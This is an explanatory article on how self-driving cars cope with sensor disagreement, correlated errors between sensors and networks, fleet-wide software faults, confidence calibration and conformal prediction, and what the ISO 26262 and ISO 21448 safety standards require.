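When sensors disagree, the software has to decide which to trust. If a camera reports a bus and the lidar shows a flat panel, the lidar is probably right. If radar alone reports an obstacle, it may be a real car in fog or a "ghost", an echo that reached the sensor by bouncing off another surface. Fusion networks usually settle such conflicts through learned weights that nobody can inspect in advance. Cao and colleagues instead calculated a map of how reliable each sensor is at different distances, directions and densities of lidar points. Engineers can examine this map before a car drives. Adding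 it to four existing fusion detectors improved a standard accuracy score slightly, by up to 1.3 points out of 100.

Bad weather can make both sensors fail at once. In this invented example, each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary weather and 30% in heavy rain, which falls 2% of the time. Within each kind of weather, the errors are independent. Each sensor then misses 1.58% overall, and multiplying that by itself predicts joint misses of 0.025%. The true figure is

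0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.30² = 0.19%

or nearly eight times as many, almost all of them in the rain.

Choosing sensors with different weaknesses reduces this problem. Rain and fog scatter light, which affects cameras and lidar much more than radar, according to Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. But water or dirt on a radar's cover can still impair the sensor. Radar and lidar software may also both miss stationary objects, which are hard to separate from the background, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025).

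Sensors can also be misaligned with each other even when each one works perfectly. If vibration turns a camera by one degree, objects 50 metres away appear about 0.9 metres from their lidar positions. The lidar points from a pedestrian may then fall on the wall beside the pedestrian in the camera image.

Defenders of camera-only driving systems such as Tesla's argue that people drive mainly by sight and that roads, signs and signals suit vision. Cameras are also cheap, and a system without radar doesn't have to resolve conflicts between radar and cameras. The joint-miss formula partly supports this view. A single camera system that misses 2% of pedestrians misses fewer than two systems together if each misses 5% and their κ is 0.4. It also raises fewer false alarms than a pair in which either system's report triggers action. Money may therefore be better spent on improving recognition than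 on adding another sensor.

Better recognition cannot recover what a dazzled camera never recorded. In Tesla's low-visibility crashes, the system also failed to detect in time that its cameras' view was poor. A radar that still detected the vehicle ahead would have provided the missing measurement and a warning that the camera had failed. People drive without radar, but they also crash in glare, and a machine with radar need not have that weakness.

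### Several models and whole fleets

Adding a second network to the same camera is cheaper than adding a sensor, but Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on similar pictures tend to make the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues tried to make the errors of two small networks less alike. When both networks were trained on the same pictures of handwritten letters, the correlation between their errors was 0.71. Giving them different designs barely changed the correlation. Training them on entirely separate pictures lowered it to 0.58, with each network misreading about 10% of the letters. At those rates, the formula predicts that both networks will misread the same letter 6.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

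Gottschalk and colleagues also changed the training objective to penalise shared errors, which could reduce the correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, also reduced the correlation, though not enough to make the errors independent. These were small networks on simple tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to a modern car.

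Independent errors make it easier to prove that a self-driving car is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets a target of one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours. The paper proposes combining three subsystems that use different technologies by majority vote. If their errors are independent and each has a probability p of failing in a given hour, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3p². Each subsystem could then fail about once in 55,000 hours and the car would still meet the target.

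Even a slight correlation between failures undermines this plan, because multiplying the subsystems' failure rates then understates how often they fail together. If two subsystems each have a small failure rate p, and their failures have correlation ρ, they fail together at a rate of about ρp + p². If each fails once in 55,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in 3 billion hours. With a correlation of only 0.01, that rises to about once in 5.5 million hours. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that proving a correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. Separate subsystems can still make a car much safer.

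Cars that run the same software are an extreme case of shared errors. If 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new type of road sign, about ten of them will misread it. If there is instead a 1% chance that a software update makes a fleet of 1,000 identical cars misread the sign, the expected number is still ten, but either all the cars will misread it or none will.

When every car in a fleet runs the same software, a rare fault can cause many crashes within hours, before anyone understands it. A second car doesn't provide a check on the first, because it can make the same mistake. On one day, seven Waymo cars drove into the same kind of road works. Similarly, agreement between two drones with the same software is weak evidence that they have identified a target correctly. However, a company that notices a pattern of errors in its cars can stop the whole fleet at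 once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

### Knowing when not to trust an answer

If a system can estimate when it is likely to be wrong, it can slow down, ask a person or refuse to act in those cases. The simplest way to make its confidence more accurate is temperature scaling. Engineers divide every raw score by a number T before applying softmax, choosing the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled pictures the network did not train on. In the earlier example, raw scores of 3.4, 0.85 and 0 gave "school bus" a probability of 90%. With T = 2, the scores become 1.7, 0.425 and 0, and the probability falls to 68%.

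Temperature scaling changes a model's confidence but not the label it chooses, so it corrects overconfidence but not errors. It also corrects confidence only on average. If answers given 90% confidence are right 98% of the time by day and 82% at night, they are calibrated over an equal mix of the two but overconfident at night. In conditions that the labelled pictures used to fit it did not include, even the average may be wrong.

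Software can also detect unfamiliar inputs from the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. One measure of this level is the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials. It is ln 33.30 = 3.5 for the school-bus scores but −6.5 when every score is 10 lower, and a value that low could trigger a warning. Another method is to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training pictures.

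Another option is to run several networks and treat disagreement as a warning. This works poorly for errors that the networks share, so it reveals doubtful cases better than confident mistakes. In the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, even networks with different designs and separate training pictures made nearly all the same errors on the half of the letters where they were most confident, with correlations of 0.98 or more. On the eighth where they were least confident, the correlation was 0.27.

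Detectors that warn of unfamiliar inputs also raise false alarms. One that checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 1% of them gives a false warning about every ten seconds. A car that stopped each time would be useless, so engineers have to require several warnings in a row or make the car respond more gently, for instance by slowing down.

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Engineers first take, say, 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on. For each, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a higher result means a worse answer. They then take the 90th smallest result. If it is 0.85, the set for a new picture includes every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 15%. A clear picture with probabilities of 90%,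 7% and 3% gets the set {school bus}. A foggy one with 55%, 38% and 7% gets {school bus, lorry}, and the car can act as if the object is a school bus.

If the new picture comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds however bad the network is, although a bad network will produce large, unhelpful sets.

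The guarantee also holds only on average. If one picture in twenty is foggy, a system could reach 90% by including the right label for 92% of clear pictures but only 52% of foggy ones. The guarantee fails under distribution shift, because the new picture's place in the ranking is then no longer random. The network that recognised buses only by their background would produce a set with a single label every time. In the city where half of the vehicles appear against the "wrong" background, half of those sets would be wrong, with no sign that anything had changed.

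### What safety standards ask for

For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when working equipment is not good enough for the situation. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and interference from the environment under ISO 21448. Dead pixels in a camera would therefore fall under ISO 26262 and low sun under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 would also cover a learned detector that runs correctly but fails to recognise an overturned lorry.

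Many serious cases involve both standards. For example, a slight camera misalignment and rain may each be harmless alone but together hide a pedestrian. Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. Developers can use it to test such combinations, although the paper shows only how the faults alter the data, not how many objects detectors then miss.

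Neither standard sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. Under ISO 21448, developers search for hazardous situations, including ones nobody has thought of, and decide what remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* proposes estimating that risk with a network of linked probabilities, in which one cause, such as heavy rain, can raise the miss rates of several sensors at once. This avoids multiplying overall miss rates as if the errors were independent. But the estimate can include only the shared causes that somebody has identified, and developers still need data collected in heavy rain to know how often each sensor fails under those conditions.
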